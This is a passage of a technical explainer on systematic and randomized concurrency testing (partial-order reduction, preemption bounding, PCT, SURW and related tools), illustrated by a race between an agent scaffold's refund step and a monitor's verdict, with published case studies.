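Once a scaffold gives the same result for the same scheduling choices, a test can go through its interleavings systematically instead of picking them at random. Stateless model checking does this by running the real code repeatedly under a controlled scheduler until it has covered every order that could change the result. It is called "stateless" because it saves only the list of scheduling choices, not the program's memory. To get back to an earlier point, it restarts the program and repeats the choices that led there.

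### Run, back up, run again

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Run the program to the end. Wherever more than one task could take the next step, record which task ran and which others could have.
2. Find the last point where a task could have run next but no run has tried it yet.
3. Restart the program, repeat the recorded choices up to that point, let the untried task go next, and continue to the end.
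4. Go back to step 2 until there is nothing left to try.

Suppose the first run of the refund example finishes the agent task before the monitor starts, which gives a1 a2 a3 m1 m2. After a3, only the monitor's task is left, so the last choice between the two tasks came after a2. The second run repeats a1 and a2 and then takes m1. Continuing like this produces all ten orders, and the test checks Hold, Deny and the other conditions on each one. If a condition fails, repeating the same list of choices reproduces the failure.

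Restarting takes time, but recognizing previously visited states is harder because the tool would need a standard description of everything in a large program's memory. Flanagan and Godefroid (2005), in *Dynamic partial-order reduction for model checking software*, say that producing this description takes too much computation to be practical.

Ten runs are no trouble, but for longer tasks a practical tool has to leave most of the interleavings out without missing a bug.

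### Which orders count as the same

Flanagan and Godefroid call two steps independent if neither can enable or block the other and running them in either order leads to the same state. Otherwise, the steps are dependent. Tools usually apply a simpler rule and treat steps of different tasks as dependent if they use the same shared object and at least one changes it. Two reads of the stop flag are independent, but a read and a write are not. Steps of the same task always count as dependent, because the program fixes their order.

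The tool uses these pairs to work out the run's happens-before order. One step happens before another if it came earlier in the run and the two are dependent, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. In the run a1 m1 a2 m2 a3, for example, a2 happens before m2 because a2 reads the flag that m2 sets. But m1 and a2 are unordered, because m1 only inspects the tool call.

Two runs with the same happens-before order belong to the same equivalence class, because swapping neighbouring independent steps turns one into the other. Testing one run from each class is enough to find every failed assertion and every deadlock (a state in which all tasks wait for one another). If two tasks take 10 steps each, and only one step in each task touches a shared object, their 184,756 interleavings fall into two classes.

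The refund example has two dependent pairs across the tasks. Both a2 and m2 use the stop flag, and both a3 and m2 write to the log of decisions and payments that the test checks. The ten orders therefore fall into three classes: blocked refunds, ignored verdicts and late verdicts.

### Finding the classes while the program runs

Dynamic partial-order reduction, which Flanagan and Godefroid introduced, finds these classes without knowing them in advance. It gives each point in a run a backtracking set, which lists the tasks to try next. At first, the set contains only the task that ran. Before each new step, the algorithm searches for the latest earlier step that depends on the new step and could have come after it. If there is one, the algorithm adds the new step's task to the backtracking set of the point just before that earlier step.

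For the refund, the search goes like this:

- **a1 a2 a3 m1 m2 (late verdict).** Before m2 runs, the latest step that depends on it is a3, because both write to the log. The algorithm adds the monitor's task to the set just before a3.
- **a1 a2 m1 m2 a3 (ignored verdict).** This run repeats a1 and a2 and then switches to the monitor. The latest step that m2 depends on is now a2, because of the flag, so the algorithm adds the monitor's task to the set just before a2.
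- **a1 m1 m2 a2 a3 (blocked).** Before m2 runs, there is no earlier step of the agent task that depends on it. The search has nothing new to add and ends.

The first run could have added an entry for a2 as well, but it didn't need to, because the second run found it.

The original algorithm alone would take six runs here, since it also tries orders such as a1 a2 m1 a3 m2, which is another late verdict. An older technique, sleep sets, prevents this by marking each step the search has already tried from a given point. The search then skips that step until another step that depends on it has run. Flanagan and Godefroid recommend combining the algorithm with sleep sets, which here takes only the three runs above.

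The method is called dynamic because it works out the dependencies from what the program did in each run. Earlier methods analysed the source code beforehand, which often isn't enough to tell whether two tasks will touch the same data. Flanagan and Godefroid demonstrated the difference with a program whose threads each store four messages in a shared table. A message's content determines its place in the table, so an analysis of the code has to allow for collisions between any two threads. No collisions occur with up to 11 threads, and the dynamic method finished after a single run. The older method had to explore a number of orders that grew rapidly as threads were added.

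When threads conflict, the number of classes grows quickly with the number of threads. *Parsimonious Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2024) reports 4,096 classes for the same program with 15 threads and 262,144 with 17. Partial-order reduction removes repetition, but a program with many real conflicts still has many classes to explore.

### The test's own log has to count

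The search above found three classes because it treated the log as something the two tasks share. The log belongs to the test, however, and a tool that tracks only the scaffold's variables would miss it. The stop flag would then be the only shared object, and the ten orders would fall into two classes:

| Orders | Log counts as shared | Log does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Three with the refund blocked | Class 1 | Class 1 |
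| Three with an ignored verdict | Class 2 | Class 2 |
| Four with a late verdict | Class 3 | Class 2 |

The search would then run only one of the seven orders in which the refund goes out. Deny fails in all seven, so the developer would still learn that something is wrong. But that run might show only a late verdict or only an ignored one, and those faults have different causes.

If the monitor allows the refund, the search could miss the fault completely. m2 then records "allow" and leaves the flag alone, so the two tasks share nothing unless the log counts as shared state. If the search ignores the log, all ten orders form one class and it stops after one run. If that run is m1 m2 a1 a2 a3, every condition passes and the tool reports full coverage, although the scaffold pays before it has a decision in four of the ten orders. If the log counts, there are two classes, and the second fails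 Hold.

The developer therefore has to make sure that any two events whose order matters to the oracle are dependent steps. The simplest way is to write both to one object that the tool tracks, but some newer tools need more than that. *Data-Centric Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Chalupa, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) treats two runs as equivalent if every read gets its value from the same write in both, which can reduce the number of classes exponentially. But if the tasks write to the log and never read from it, late and ignored verdicts fall into one class again.

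*Awaiting for Godot* (Jonsson, Lång and Sagonas, 2022) treats two atomic additions to the same shared counter as independent if the program never uses the values they return. A test that numbers its events with such a counter should store each number in the log entry, so that the tool distinguishes between different orders of the additions.

Recording everything in a single log has the opposite problem of making the tool try orders that don't matter. If ten unrelated refunds each write one entry to the same log, the tool has to try all 10! = 3,628,800 orders of those entries, even though no condition compares one refund with another. Giving each refund its own log removes these conflicts. But the condition Stop compares effects with the cancellation of a whole run, so a cancellation then has to appear in the log of every refund in that run.

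### What "optimal" versions add

Flanagan and Godefroid's algorithm guarantees at least one run from each class, while an optimal algorithm guarantees exactly one. Their algorithm stores only the first step of each new branch. After that step, the run can take any path, so it may never reach the pair of steps it was meant to reverse, and it can then end in a class that an earlier run already covered. Optimal algorithms avoid this by storing the whole path up to the second step of the pair.

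In the worst case, the memory needed for those stored paths grows exponentially with the size of the program. Abdulla and colleagues' algorithm, POP, follows each new path immediately instead of saving it for later. If the longest run has n steps, POP has at most n(n−1)/2 unfinished branches at once. It also reverses each pair of conflicting steps only once, and uses a compact description of the sleep sets, which can otherwise become exponentially large.

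The test program that needed the most memory has 2,366,924 classes. On it, an older optimal algorithm used 22,383 megabytes and took 73 minutes, while POP used 90 megabytes and took 33 minutes. TruSt, an earlier algorithm from *Truly Stateless, Optimal Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (Kokologiannakis, Marmanis and colleagues, 2022), also avoids the memory problem. Its branches share no data, so many machines can divide the work between them. TruSt represents each run as a graph and has to check that the graph is consistent, which is slow for long runs. On a program with very long runs but only four classes, it took 1,413 seconds, compared with 0.9 seconds for POP.

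For an agent scaffold, speed is likely to matter more than memory. POP completed almost 1,200 runs per second on a small C program. If one run of a scaffold test takes 50 milliseconds, the same 2.4 million classes would take 33 hours on one machine, even with an optimal algorithm. A race test should therefore contain only the tasks and shared objects needed to produce the failure, such as one refund, one monitor and one cancellation.

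### Runs have to end

The search backs up only after a run finishes, so it can't handle a program that runs forever. A test with a scripted model usually ends when the script does. A more common obstacle is a loop that waits for something, such as one that repeatedly checks whether somebody has approved the refund. The scheduler can run that loop any number of times before the approval arrives, and each number of repetitions counts as a separate class.

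Developers can limit the number of rounds, but Jonsson and colleagues point out that a low limit may hide failures and a high one may be too slow. Their better solution, for loops whose repeated rounds change nothing, is to replace the loop with a single step that can run only when the condition is true. In a small program where one thread waits for another to set a variable, this leaves one class instead of infinitely many. It also lets the tool recognize a loop that would never end. With a limit on rounds, such a loop is hard to distinguish from one that checked too early. In a Python scaffold, the developer can often do the same by waiting for an event object instead of polling.

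Smart-home apps react to events for as long as they are installed, so they can run indefinitely. *Stateful Dynamic Partial Order Reduction for Model Checking Event-Driven Applications* (Trimananda, Luo and colleagues, 2021) studied pairs of these apps. In one pair, the first app unlocks the door when it detects smoke, and the second locks it when somebody leaves the house. If a person flees from a fire, the second app can relock the door. Unlike a stateless model checker, the paper's tool stores the program's states so that it can stop when it reaches one it has already explored. Adding partial-order reduction made the search seven times faster on average and let it finish for 69 pairs that it could not finish before. To use this method on a scaffold, a tool would have to compare complete states of the scaffold, including its conversation history and pending approvals.

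### Runs have to repeat

Backing up works only if the program does the same thing when the scheduler makes the same choices. CHESS, Microsoft's tool for concurrent Windows programs, tolerates some deviation, as Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues explain in *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*. During a replay, the task that should run next may be blocked or may perform different operations from last time. CHESS then lets the run finish and tries the same choices once more. If that also fails, it moves on and leaves that part of the search unexplored.

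One common reason repeated runs differ is that a program sets something up the first time it needs it. For example, a scaffold might open its connection to the payment service for the first refund and reuse it afterwards, so the second run has fewer steps than the first. CHESS handles this by running the test a few times before the search begins. This makes later runs repeatable, but the search can no longer find races that occur during the setup.

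These compromises make sense for a tool that has to work on other people's programs. For a safety check, it would be better to report every deviation, because otherwise a search that skipped some orders can look the same as one that tried them and found no faults.

### Trying the simplest orders first

Even after partial-order reduction, a large program can have too many classes of orderings to test them all. CHESS therefore starts with runs that have few preemptions, which are switches away from a task that could have continued. This strategy, called preemption bounding, relies on the observation that a few preemptions in the wrong places are enough to trigger most concurrency bugs. Musuvathi and colleagues reproduced some very serious bugs with only two preemptions.

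Two tasks of 500 steps each have a 300-digit number of possible interleavings. Only 499,002 of them have two preemptions or fewer. In general, for a program with k steps in total, the number of interleavings with c preemptions grows in proportion to k^c, while the total number of interleavings grows exponentially with k.

The ten refund orders divide up as follows:

| Preemptions | Blocked | Ignored verdict | Late verdict |
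|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A search without preemptions finds the late verdict, because the verdict is late whenever the agent finishes before the monitor starts. A search that allows one preemption also finds the ignored verdict. An event loop never interrupts a task between waits, so a test scheduler would have to count a preemption whenever it switches away from a task that is ready to continue.

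CHESS also lets testers exclude libraries that they trust to work correctly with several threads. It does not switch tasks inside those libraries, which makes the search much smaller. In a scaffold, a developer could exclude the code that parses the model's reply, but not the code that stores approvals. A search with such limits can find bugs but can't prove that there are none. If it finishes with a limit of two preemptions, the developer knows only that no order within that limit breaks a condition.

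### Programs built around an event loop

Agent code that runs on an event loop is a special case because all its tasks share the loop. An ordinary tool may treat the loop as a lock that only one task can hold at a time. Taking a lock changes it, so every piece of work on the loop then conflicts with every other piece. *Tailoring Stateless Model Checking for Event-Driven Multi-Threaded Programs* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2023) reports that n threads that each send one unrelated message to the same handler can cause n! runs in a standard tool. With eight messages, that is 40,320 runs when one would be enough.

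The Event-DPOR algorithm compares what the messages do. Two messages conflict only if they use the same data and at least one of them changes it. Reversing a conflict is harder here than with ordinary threads because a handler has to finish one message before it starts the next, so the algorithm may have to move several whole messages to reverse a single pair of steps. Checking whether a new order repeats an old one is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. However, a series of quick tests was enough for all the programs in the study.

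For a Python scaffold, a "message" would be the code that a task runs between two waits. Steps a2 and a3 would form one message if the code doesn't wait between them. Event-DPOR assumes that a handler can take its messages in any order, but Python's event loop generally takes them in the order they became ready. A tool for Python would therefore have to vary when the model, the monitor and the payment service reply, while keeping the loop's order.

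### A telephone switch that suspended calls

VeriSoft, from Bell Laboratories, was among the first tools to search real code this way. Godefroid, Hanmer and Jagadeesan (1998), in *Model Checking Without a Model*, used it on a program that monitored the processors in a telephone switch. The program periodically sent a message to another processor and timed the reply. If too many replies were late or missing, it temporarily stopped routing new calls through that processor. The program had run for several years in more than a hundred switches, and some of them had stopped routing calls for no apparent reason.

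The program's original developers were no longer available, so a new team had read the code and written a description of its behaviour. VeriSoft tested that description against the code. The description said the program would never stop routing calls if replies alternated between on time and slightly late, but VeriSoft immediately produced a run in which it stopped. The new team had missed that the code could add two to a counter for a late reply but subtracted only one for a reply on time.

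The document also stated that the program always left an intermediate stage after a fixed time. A few minutes of searching found a run in which the program was still in that stage after 100 rounds of messages. While studying these runs, Godefroid and colleagues noticed that the result could depend on the order in which the program handled two replies. They then built a case by hand in which two identical switches received the same messages but reacted differently because one had started a round earlier.

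The search could also show that something was impossible. To find the fewest rounds after which the program could stop routing calls, VeriSoft explored every possible sequence up to one round less. This took about eight hours and covered more than three million states. Lucent, the company that made the switch, decided to include the resulting repairs in its next commercial release. *Software Model Checking in Practice* (2002) reports that VeriSoft was later used on, among other software, the program that set up mobile calls on thousands of Lucent's base stations.

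### A cancellation that CHESS caught in twenty seconds

CHESS found 27 bugs in eight Microsoft systems, from small libraries to a research operating system. Nobody had known about 25 of them, and 21 of those had never shown up in months of stress tests. The other four had occasionally made tests fail, but the testers could not find the cause. One bug in a basic library had caused more than 30 test failures that had seemed unrelated.

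One of the bugs closely resembles an ignored verdict. In a library for passing tasks between threads, one worker registered to process a group of tasks while another was cancelling the whole group. The cancelling code did not set a field that marks a cancellation as under way. If the scheduler paused that code after the first task, the other worker could not detect the cancellation and went on to process the tasks. The library's nightly tests had run this scenario up to millions of times, and it had failed once, after many months without a failure. CHESS found the fault in just over twenty seconds, after 6,737 interleavings. Connecting CHESS to the existing tests, isolating the failing one and reproducing the bug took less than an hour.

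The testers had to simplify their stress tests before CHESS could use them. They reduced the number of threads, since the search could produce unusual orders without many of them. They also removed the random sleeps they had added to vary the timing. CHESS gives sleeping threads low priority, on the assumption that they have nothing useful to do, so the sleeps reduced the search's coverage. A developer who has added sleeps to a scaffold's tests to provoke races may have to remove them before using a similar tool.

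### Databases and data centres

MODIST applies the same approach to systems that run on several machines. It controls the order of messages and threads, and it can drop messages, cut network connections and crash machines. Yang, Chen and colleagues report in *MODIST* that the tool found 35 bugs in three systems: the database Berkeley DB and two programs that keep copies of data consistent across machines. One of those two programs had helped run data centres with more than 100,000 machines for over two years. Ten of the bugs were flaws in the core protocols, the rules by which the machines cooperate, with at least two in each system.

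Distributed systems rely heavily on timeouts, which are often written as ordinary comparisons of the current time with a deadline. MODIST finds these comparisons by analysing the code around each call that reads the clock, and tries both outcomes. A virtual clock lets it skip the waiting, which made some runs up to 216 times faster than normal. A scaffold's approval timeouts can be written the same way, so a test that controls only the official timer functions would miss them.

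Yang and colleagues also measured how many different protocol states each search strategy reached. Dynamic partial-order reduction did well when there were few possible states but poorly when there were many. It starts by making changes near the end of a run, so it can spend all its time on variations of the first run's last steps. Starting the reduction from several randomly chosen runs gave the best results.

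Developers who use SAMC, a 2014 tool for systems such as ZooKeeper, Hadoop and Cassandra, write short rules based on their knowledge of the system. SAMC uses these rules to reduce the number of orders by identifying which messages, crashes and restarts can't affect each other. A general tool has to treat two messages to the same machine as conflicting, but a rule can specify when the machine will ignore one of them. SAMC found complicated bugs ten to a thousand times faster than earlier tools, but an incorrect rule can make the search skip the order that contains the bug.

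Researchers used Concuerror, a tool for the programming language Erlang, to help choose a method for repairing CORFU, a log stored across several machines, after one machine fails. Concuerror quickly found bugs in the first two methods they tried and found none in the third.

### How much was real code?

| Tool | What it ran | What people wrote by hand |
|---|---|---|
| VeriSoft | The switch's monitoring program, translated automatically from assembly language to C | A stand-in for the other processor and the network, plus assertions |
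| CHESS | Unmodified programs with simplified versions of their tests | Wrappers for the system functions that control threads (134 for Windows) |
| MODIST | Unmodified distributed systems | Wrappers for 82 Windows functions, a short configuration file for each system, and optional assertions |
| SAMC | The systems' own code | Rules about which events are independent |
| Concuerror | Models of the repair methods, written in Erlang | The models themselves |

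Wrappers are the easiest of these to justify because a team writes them only once for each platform. A model of the system takes more work and may leave out the detail that causes the bug. VeriSoft needed only a stand-in for the system's environment, and Godefroid and colleagues had their first tests running within hours.

Like the telephone switch, an agent scaffold can run its own code unchanged, with stand-ins for everything around it. VeriSoft has a function for these stand-ins that returns a whole number between zero and a chosen limit, and the search tries every value. Godefroid and colleagues used it to decide whether the network lost a message and how many replies arrived at once. In a refund test, the same function could decide whether the reviewer approves, rejects or clicks twice, so that the search tries each response in every order that matters. Each choice multiplies the number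 of runs. Three possible responses to each of five approval requests give 243 combinations, before counting different orderings of the steps.

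## How do randomized schedulers find rare orderings, and how likely are they to succeed?

An exhaustive search loses its guarantee when a program has too many classes of orderings to check them all. A randomized scheduler instead picks the order of steps at random, using a rule designed to expose bugs, and the developer runs it with as many seeds as time allows. For some rules, the developer can calculate the minimum chance that one run will trigger a bug of a given kind. The choice of rule matters because the most obvious one almost never produces certain orderings in a long program.

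### Tossing a coin at every step

A random walk gives every task that can continue an equal chance of taking the next step. In the refund example, the scheduler tosses a coin between the agent's task and the monitor's task until one finishes, and then the other runs alone. The order m1 m2 a1 a2 a3 takes two tosses, so its probability is 1/4, while m1 a1 a2 m2 a3 takes four and has probability 1/16.

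| Outcome | Probabilities of its orders | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Ignored verdict | 1/16, 1/16, 1/16 | 3/16 |
| Late verdict | 1/8, 1/16, 1/16, 1/16 | 5/16 |

With these odds, 15 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one ignored verdict.

A random walk is much less likely to produce a late verdict when the agent's task is longer. Suppose the agent needs 20 steps to prepare and commit the refund, while the monitor still needs two. The verdict is late only if the agent takes all 20 steps before the monitor takes its second. The random walk produces such an order about once in 95,000 runs, so a developer would need about 286,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The random walk ignores how long each step takes, but in production one step of a slow monitor can take longer than 20 quick steps of the agent, so the same order might happen every day.

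Weighting the coin that a scheduler flips to choose the next thread does not solve the problem of finding rare orderings. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues) gives an example with two threads, each of which begins by checking a variable that the other changes in its last step. A check fails only if the coin picks the other thread at every step until that thread finishes. With a fair coin, the chance of this halves with every added step. Weighting the coin towards one thread makes the bug that requires that thread to run first more likely, but makes the other bug less likely.

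### Random priorities instead of coin tosses

In 2010, Burckhardt and colleagues published an alternative, probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), which makes only a handful of random choices per run, however long the program is. The developer supplies the number of tasks n, the number of steps k, and the bug depth d that the run should aim for.

1. Give the n tasks different priorities in random order. Keep d−1 lower priorities in reserve.
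2. Pick d−1 random step numbers between 1 and k as change points, and assign one of the reserved priorities to each.
3. At every step, run the task with the highest priority among those that can continue. When the run reaches a change point, lower the priority of the task that has just taken the step.

Bug depth is the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to trigger a bug. A late verdict has depth 1, because it only requires a3 to come before m2. An ignored verdict has depth 2, because a2 must come before m2, and m2 before a3. Many familiar bugs are equally shallow. Using an object before another thread has created it usually has depth 1, and a deadlock in which two threads each hold the lock the other needs has depth 2. An "if" in the code can add a constraint, since the program must also take the branch that contains the faulty step.

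With d = 1, PCT has no change points, so it runs the highest-priority task until that task finishes or has to wait. In the version with 20 agent steps, half of PCT's runs end in a late verdict, compared with one in 95,000 for the random walk.

With d = 2, PCT makes two random choices in the original refund example. Either task can have the higher priority, and the change point can follow any of the five steps. This gives ten equally likely combinations:

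| Change point after | Agent starts with the higher priority | Monitor starts with the higher priority |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | a1 m1 m2 a2 a3: blocked | m1 a1 a2 a3 m2: late verdict |
| Step 2 | a1 a2 m1 m2 a3: ignored verdict | m1 m2 a1 a2 a3: blocked |
| Step 3, 4 or 5 | a1 a2 a3 m1 m2: late verdict | m1 m2 a1 a2 a3: blocked |

Of the ten combinations, one produces an ignored verdict, four produce a late one, and five block the refund. PCT can reach only five of the ten orders at this depth, but those five include every outcome.

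### Why the guarantee holds

Burckhardt and colleagues proved that one run of PCT triggers a bug of depth d with a probability of at least

1 / (n · k^(d−1)).

The ignored verdict shows where the two factors come from. The agent has to reach a2 before the monitor reaches m2, so the monitor must start with the lowest priority, which has a 1/n chance. Then the agent has to stop between a2 and a3, so the change point must fall after exactly the right step, which has a 1/k chance. PCT makes the two choices independently, so the probabilities multiply.

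With three or more tasks, the monitor must have the lowest priority of all, not just a lower one than the agent, to guarantee that it doesn't record its denial too early. The agent might have to wait for a third task, such as one that fetches the order. If that task ranked below the monitor, the monitor would run during the wait and record its denial then. This is why the formula contains 1/n and not 1/2.

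Each further constraint needs one more change point in the right place, which contributes another factor of 1/k. The reserved priorities ensure that the steps PCT holds back then run in the required order. In the full proof, Burckhardt and colleagues compare PCT with a second scheduler that is given the constraints and changes priorities at exactly the right moments. PCT produces the same run as this scheduler whenever its random choices match, and they calculate how often that happens.

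The formula gives these minimum chances:

| Tasks | Steps | Bug depth | Minimum chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 8,986 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 3,000,000 | About 9 million |

If each run of the scaffold takes 50 milliseconds, 8,986 runs take seven and a half minutes and nine million take about five days. PCT is therefore practical for shallow bugs, but its guarantee helps little with deep ones.

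The guarantee also helps interpret a test that finds nothing. If that test had a depth-2 bug, 8,986 runs would have exposed it with a probability of at least 95%. For a depth-3 bug, the same runs guarantee only a 0.3% chance. The 95% figure is not the probability that the scaffold is correct, because the script or the oracle may still miss other faults.

### Making the guarantee more useful

A developer usually doesn't know the depth of an undiscovered bug, so Burckhardt and colleagues' tool picks the depth d at random for each run. It estimates the number of steps k by counting the steps in the previous run.

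Reducing k has the largest effect. A change of priority matters only before a step that communicates with another task, because moving the change among local steps gives the same result. The tool therefore counts only operations such as taking a lock or using a shared variable. If just 50 of the 1,000 steps in the table use anything shared, the number of runs needed for a depth-2 bug falls from 8,986 to 448. The tool also skips the parts of a run in which only one thread can continue. For an agent, that would exclude most of the time before the first tool call.

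The formula describes the worst case. Actual rates can be much higher because a program often has several places where a switch triggers the same bug, and their probabilities add up. Burckhardt and colleagues ran six programs with known bugs a million times each. In Dryad, a system for distributing work across machines, the guaranteed rate was 0.002% and the measured rate was 16.4%. A million runs of a stress test under heavy load never triggered that bug, and neither did a method that inserts random sleeps.

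In one of the six programs, the measured rate was 49.16%, slightly below the guaranteed 50%, because of a safeguard against endless loops. Under strict priorities, a high-priority task that keeps checking whether a low-priority one has finished would check forever, because the low-priority task would never run. The tool therefore sometimes lowers the priority of a task that seems to make no progress. Testing a scaffold that polls for a reviewer's decision would require the same safeguard, or the test would hang.

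PCT also found a previously unknown bug in both Firefox and Internet Explorer, in runs that aimed at depth 1. The Firefox test had 12 threads and performed 38.4 million operations that could affect another thread. For a test of that size, the guaranteed chance is 1 in 12 at depth 1, where the length of the run doesn't matter, but only 1 in 461 million at depth 2.

### Priorities for messages

PCT assigns priorities to threads that last for most of the run. In a distributed system, the order in which messages arrive matters more than the order in which threads run, and a machine may handle thousands of messages. An agent scaffold is similar if it starts a short task for every tool call, reply and approval.

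Kulahcioglu Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues (2018), in *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, extended the method to this case. Their scheduler groups events into chains in which each event can happen only after the one before it, such as a request, its reply and the next request. It assigns priorities to chains instead of threads, and builds the chains while the program runs because the program's messages aren't known in advance.

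The guarantee becomes 1/(w² · n^(d−1)), where n is now the number of events. The width w is the size of the largest set of events in which none has to come before another. For a run with 1,000 events and a width of three, the chance of finding a bug of depth 2 is at least 1 in 9,000. This minimum is a third of the one for three threads with 1,000 steps, but splitting the same work among more short tasks doesn't lower it. The tool found bugs in ZooKeeper, which helps servers coordinate, and in the database Cassandra.

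Consensus programs, which let several machines agree on a value even if some of them fail, allow a narrower search. *Testing Consensus Implementations using Communication Closure* (Drăgoi, Enea and colleagues, 2020) trea​ts each run as a series of synchronized rounds in which some messages get lost, and picks a limited number of failures at random. This method found previously unknown bugs in production systems including ZooKeeper and Cassandra, and the recorded runs were easier to understand than ones with arbitrary delays.

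### Spending fewer runs on equivalent orders

Many different orders have the same result, so a random walk often tries a new order without testing anything new. *Partial Order Aware Concurrency Sampling* (Yuan, Yang and Gu, 2018) introduced partial-order sampling, which combines random priorities with the idea behind partial-order reduction. The method gives each waiting step a random priority and runs the step with the highest. It then assigns new random priorities to the waiting steps that conflict with the one that ran and leaves the other priorities unchanged. This guarantees every class of equivalent orders a minimum chance of appearing.

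In the refund example, m2 draws a new priority if it is waiting when the agent reads the stop flag. It then has an even chance of running before a3, whatever happened earlier. Across all the cases, the chance of an ignored verdict is 15% and the chance of a late one is 35%.

When every step conflicts with every other, the method behaves just like a random walk and loses its advantage (Zhao, Wolff and colleagues, 2025, *Selectively Uniform Concurrency Testing*). This would happen in a test where every step writes to one shared log.

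Zhao and colleagues wanted every order to be equally likely. Their solution is to choose each task with a probability proportional to the number of steps it has left. At the start of the refund example, the agent has three steps left and the monitor has two, so the agent goes first with probability 3/5. The chance of the order a1 a2 m1 m2 a3 is

3/5 × 2/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/10,

and the other nine orders have the same chance. The method works because a task with more steps left also has more possible orders that begin with its next step.

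Even when every order is equally likely, some outcomes can be much rarer than others. If both tasks write a thousand lines to an unrelated log, the orders of those writes vastly outnumber the orders that matter. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the developer select the steps that matter, and their full method, selectively uniform random walk (SURW), makes only the orders of those steps equally likely. It decides in advance which task will take the next selected step. If another task reaches a selected step first, SURW holds it until its turn. All other steps continue in random order.

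For the refund, a developer would select a2, a3 and m2, the steps that use the stop flag or write to the test's log. The agent then has two selected steps and the monitor has one. SURW puts m2 first in a third of the runs, which blocks the refund. In the rest, a2 goes first, and a3 and m2 are equally likely to go next. Each outcome therefore has a probability of 1/3, however many other steps the tasks take.

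| Scheduler | Blocked | Ignored verdict | Late verdict | Late verdict if the agent takes 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 50% | 18.75% | 31.25% | 0.001% |
| PCT, depth 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| PCT, depth 2 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 9% |
| All orders equally likely | 30% | 30% | 40% | 9% |
| SURW with three selected steps | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The five-step example is too small to show which scheduler is better. The random walk finds the ignored verdict more often than PCT there, but only because the example requires few lucky tosses. In the last column, the random walk does far worse than the others. PCT at depth 1 is the best choice for late verdicts but can't find an ignored one, so a test should use more than one depth.

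### What SURW needs to know

SURW needs an estimate of how many selected steps each task will take, which Zhao and colleagues get from a single trial run. If a bug crashes that run early, the counts will be too low. Waiting causes another error, because the counts allow for orders that can't happen. In a scaffold that correctly waits for the verdict, for example, the agent can't commit the refund before the monitor has finished. SURW can still produce every possible order, but no longer with equal probability.

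Its results also depend on which steps the developer selects. Zhao and colleagues selected shared variables at random in their main experiments. When they tested a file-transfer server, they selected every access to the file system, because changing files is the server's purpose. For an agent, the developer would similarly select every access to the stop flag, the stored approvals and the tools that have effects. A developer who has already decided what the oracle must observe has most of this list.

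SURW's advantage over PCT is largest on deep bugs. In a collection of 15 programs with 100 planted bugs each, SURW triggered 944 of the 1,500 bugs, and PCT with depth 3 triggered 379. Zhao and colleagues attribute PCT's result mainly to the depth of the bugs, which reached 12, and the length of the runs, which reached millions of steps. At that depth, the minimum chance of finding a bug that PCT guarantees is practically zero.

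### Learning from earlier runs

The schedulers so far choose each run without using what earlier runs revealed about bugs. A feedback-guided search uses the results of earlier runs to change its next attempts. *Greybox Fuzzing for Concurrency Testing* (Wolff, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the Reads-From Fuzzer, which borrows this idea from fuzzing. Fuzzing repeatedly alters a program's inputs and builds on those that lead to new behaviour, while the Reads-From Fuzzer alters the order of steps. In the refund example, it would matter whether a2 read the stop flag before or after m2 set it. The fuzzer covered the possible orders more evenly than the random scheduler that Wolff and colleagues started from.

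*REINS* uses a language model to guess where the bug is. The model reads the code and a record of which threads used which variables. It then writes a short plan that lists a few steps in a required order and the values certain variables should have. The scheduler enforces the plan and chooses everything else at random. If no failure occurs, the model revises the plan based on whether the planned order occurred.

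One of the paper's examples is a safety check that Firefox's JavaScript engine could skip. The engine checks memory accesses in a certain type of code only if a flag shows that such code is loaded. One thread removes the last piece of this code and is about to clear the flag. Another thread then loads a new piece and sets the flag. The first thread clears the flag based on an outdated count, and the engine stops making a check it still needs. The plan for this bug has four ordered steps and the value of one variable. A scaffold could have the same flaw if it stored "no checks needed" in a flag and updated the flag separately from its list of active checks.

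*REINS* triggered 38 more of the planted bugs than SURW, the next best method in that comparison, in the same time. It also found six new bugs in two real projects, three of which developers have confirmed. It detects only crashes, failed assertions and hangs. A forbidden refund causes none of these, so the developer would have to add an assertion to catch it. The plan also depends on the model's guess, so *REINS*, unlike PCT, doesn't guarantee a minimum probability of finding a bug that exists.

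### A dead storage server that still counted

Randomized schedulers have been practical enough for large companies to adopt. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (Xu, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Amazon and Microsoft have used them.

One of the most detailed accounts comes from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. *Uncovering Bugs in Distributed Storage Systems during Testing (not in Production!)* (Deligiannis, McCutchen and colleagues, 2016) describes tests with P#, an extension of the programming language C# that controls the order of messages, timeouts and failures, and can choose among them at random.

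The first system was a manager that keeps a copy of each piece of data on three servers. In its stress test, the manager occasionally failed to replace a lost copy after a very long run. The developers had looked for the cause for months, but with P#, the bug appeared in about 11 seconds.

The bug appeared only when a report from a failed server arrived after the manager had removed that server from its records. The removal reduced the number of copies on record from three to two. The late report listed the data the server had held, so the manager counted that copy again and never ordered a replacement. If this happened to all three servers, the manager would treat the data as safe when no copy was available. *Uncovering Distributed Storage System Bugs in Testing (not in Production!)* (Qadeer and Huang, 2016) reports that the repair took one line of code. The developers then ran the test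 100,000 times in less than an hour without another failure.

To make this possible, they ran the real manager with simulated servers. They replaced its network component with one that sends messages through P#, and added a function to switch off its internal timer so that P# could decide when a timeout occurs. The test code has 684 lines, compared with almost 20,000 in the manager, and took two weeks of part-time work.

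### Bugs that needed the right input

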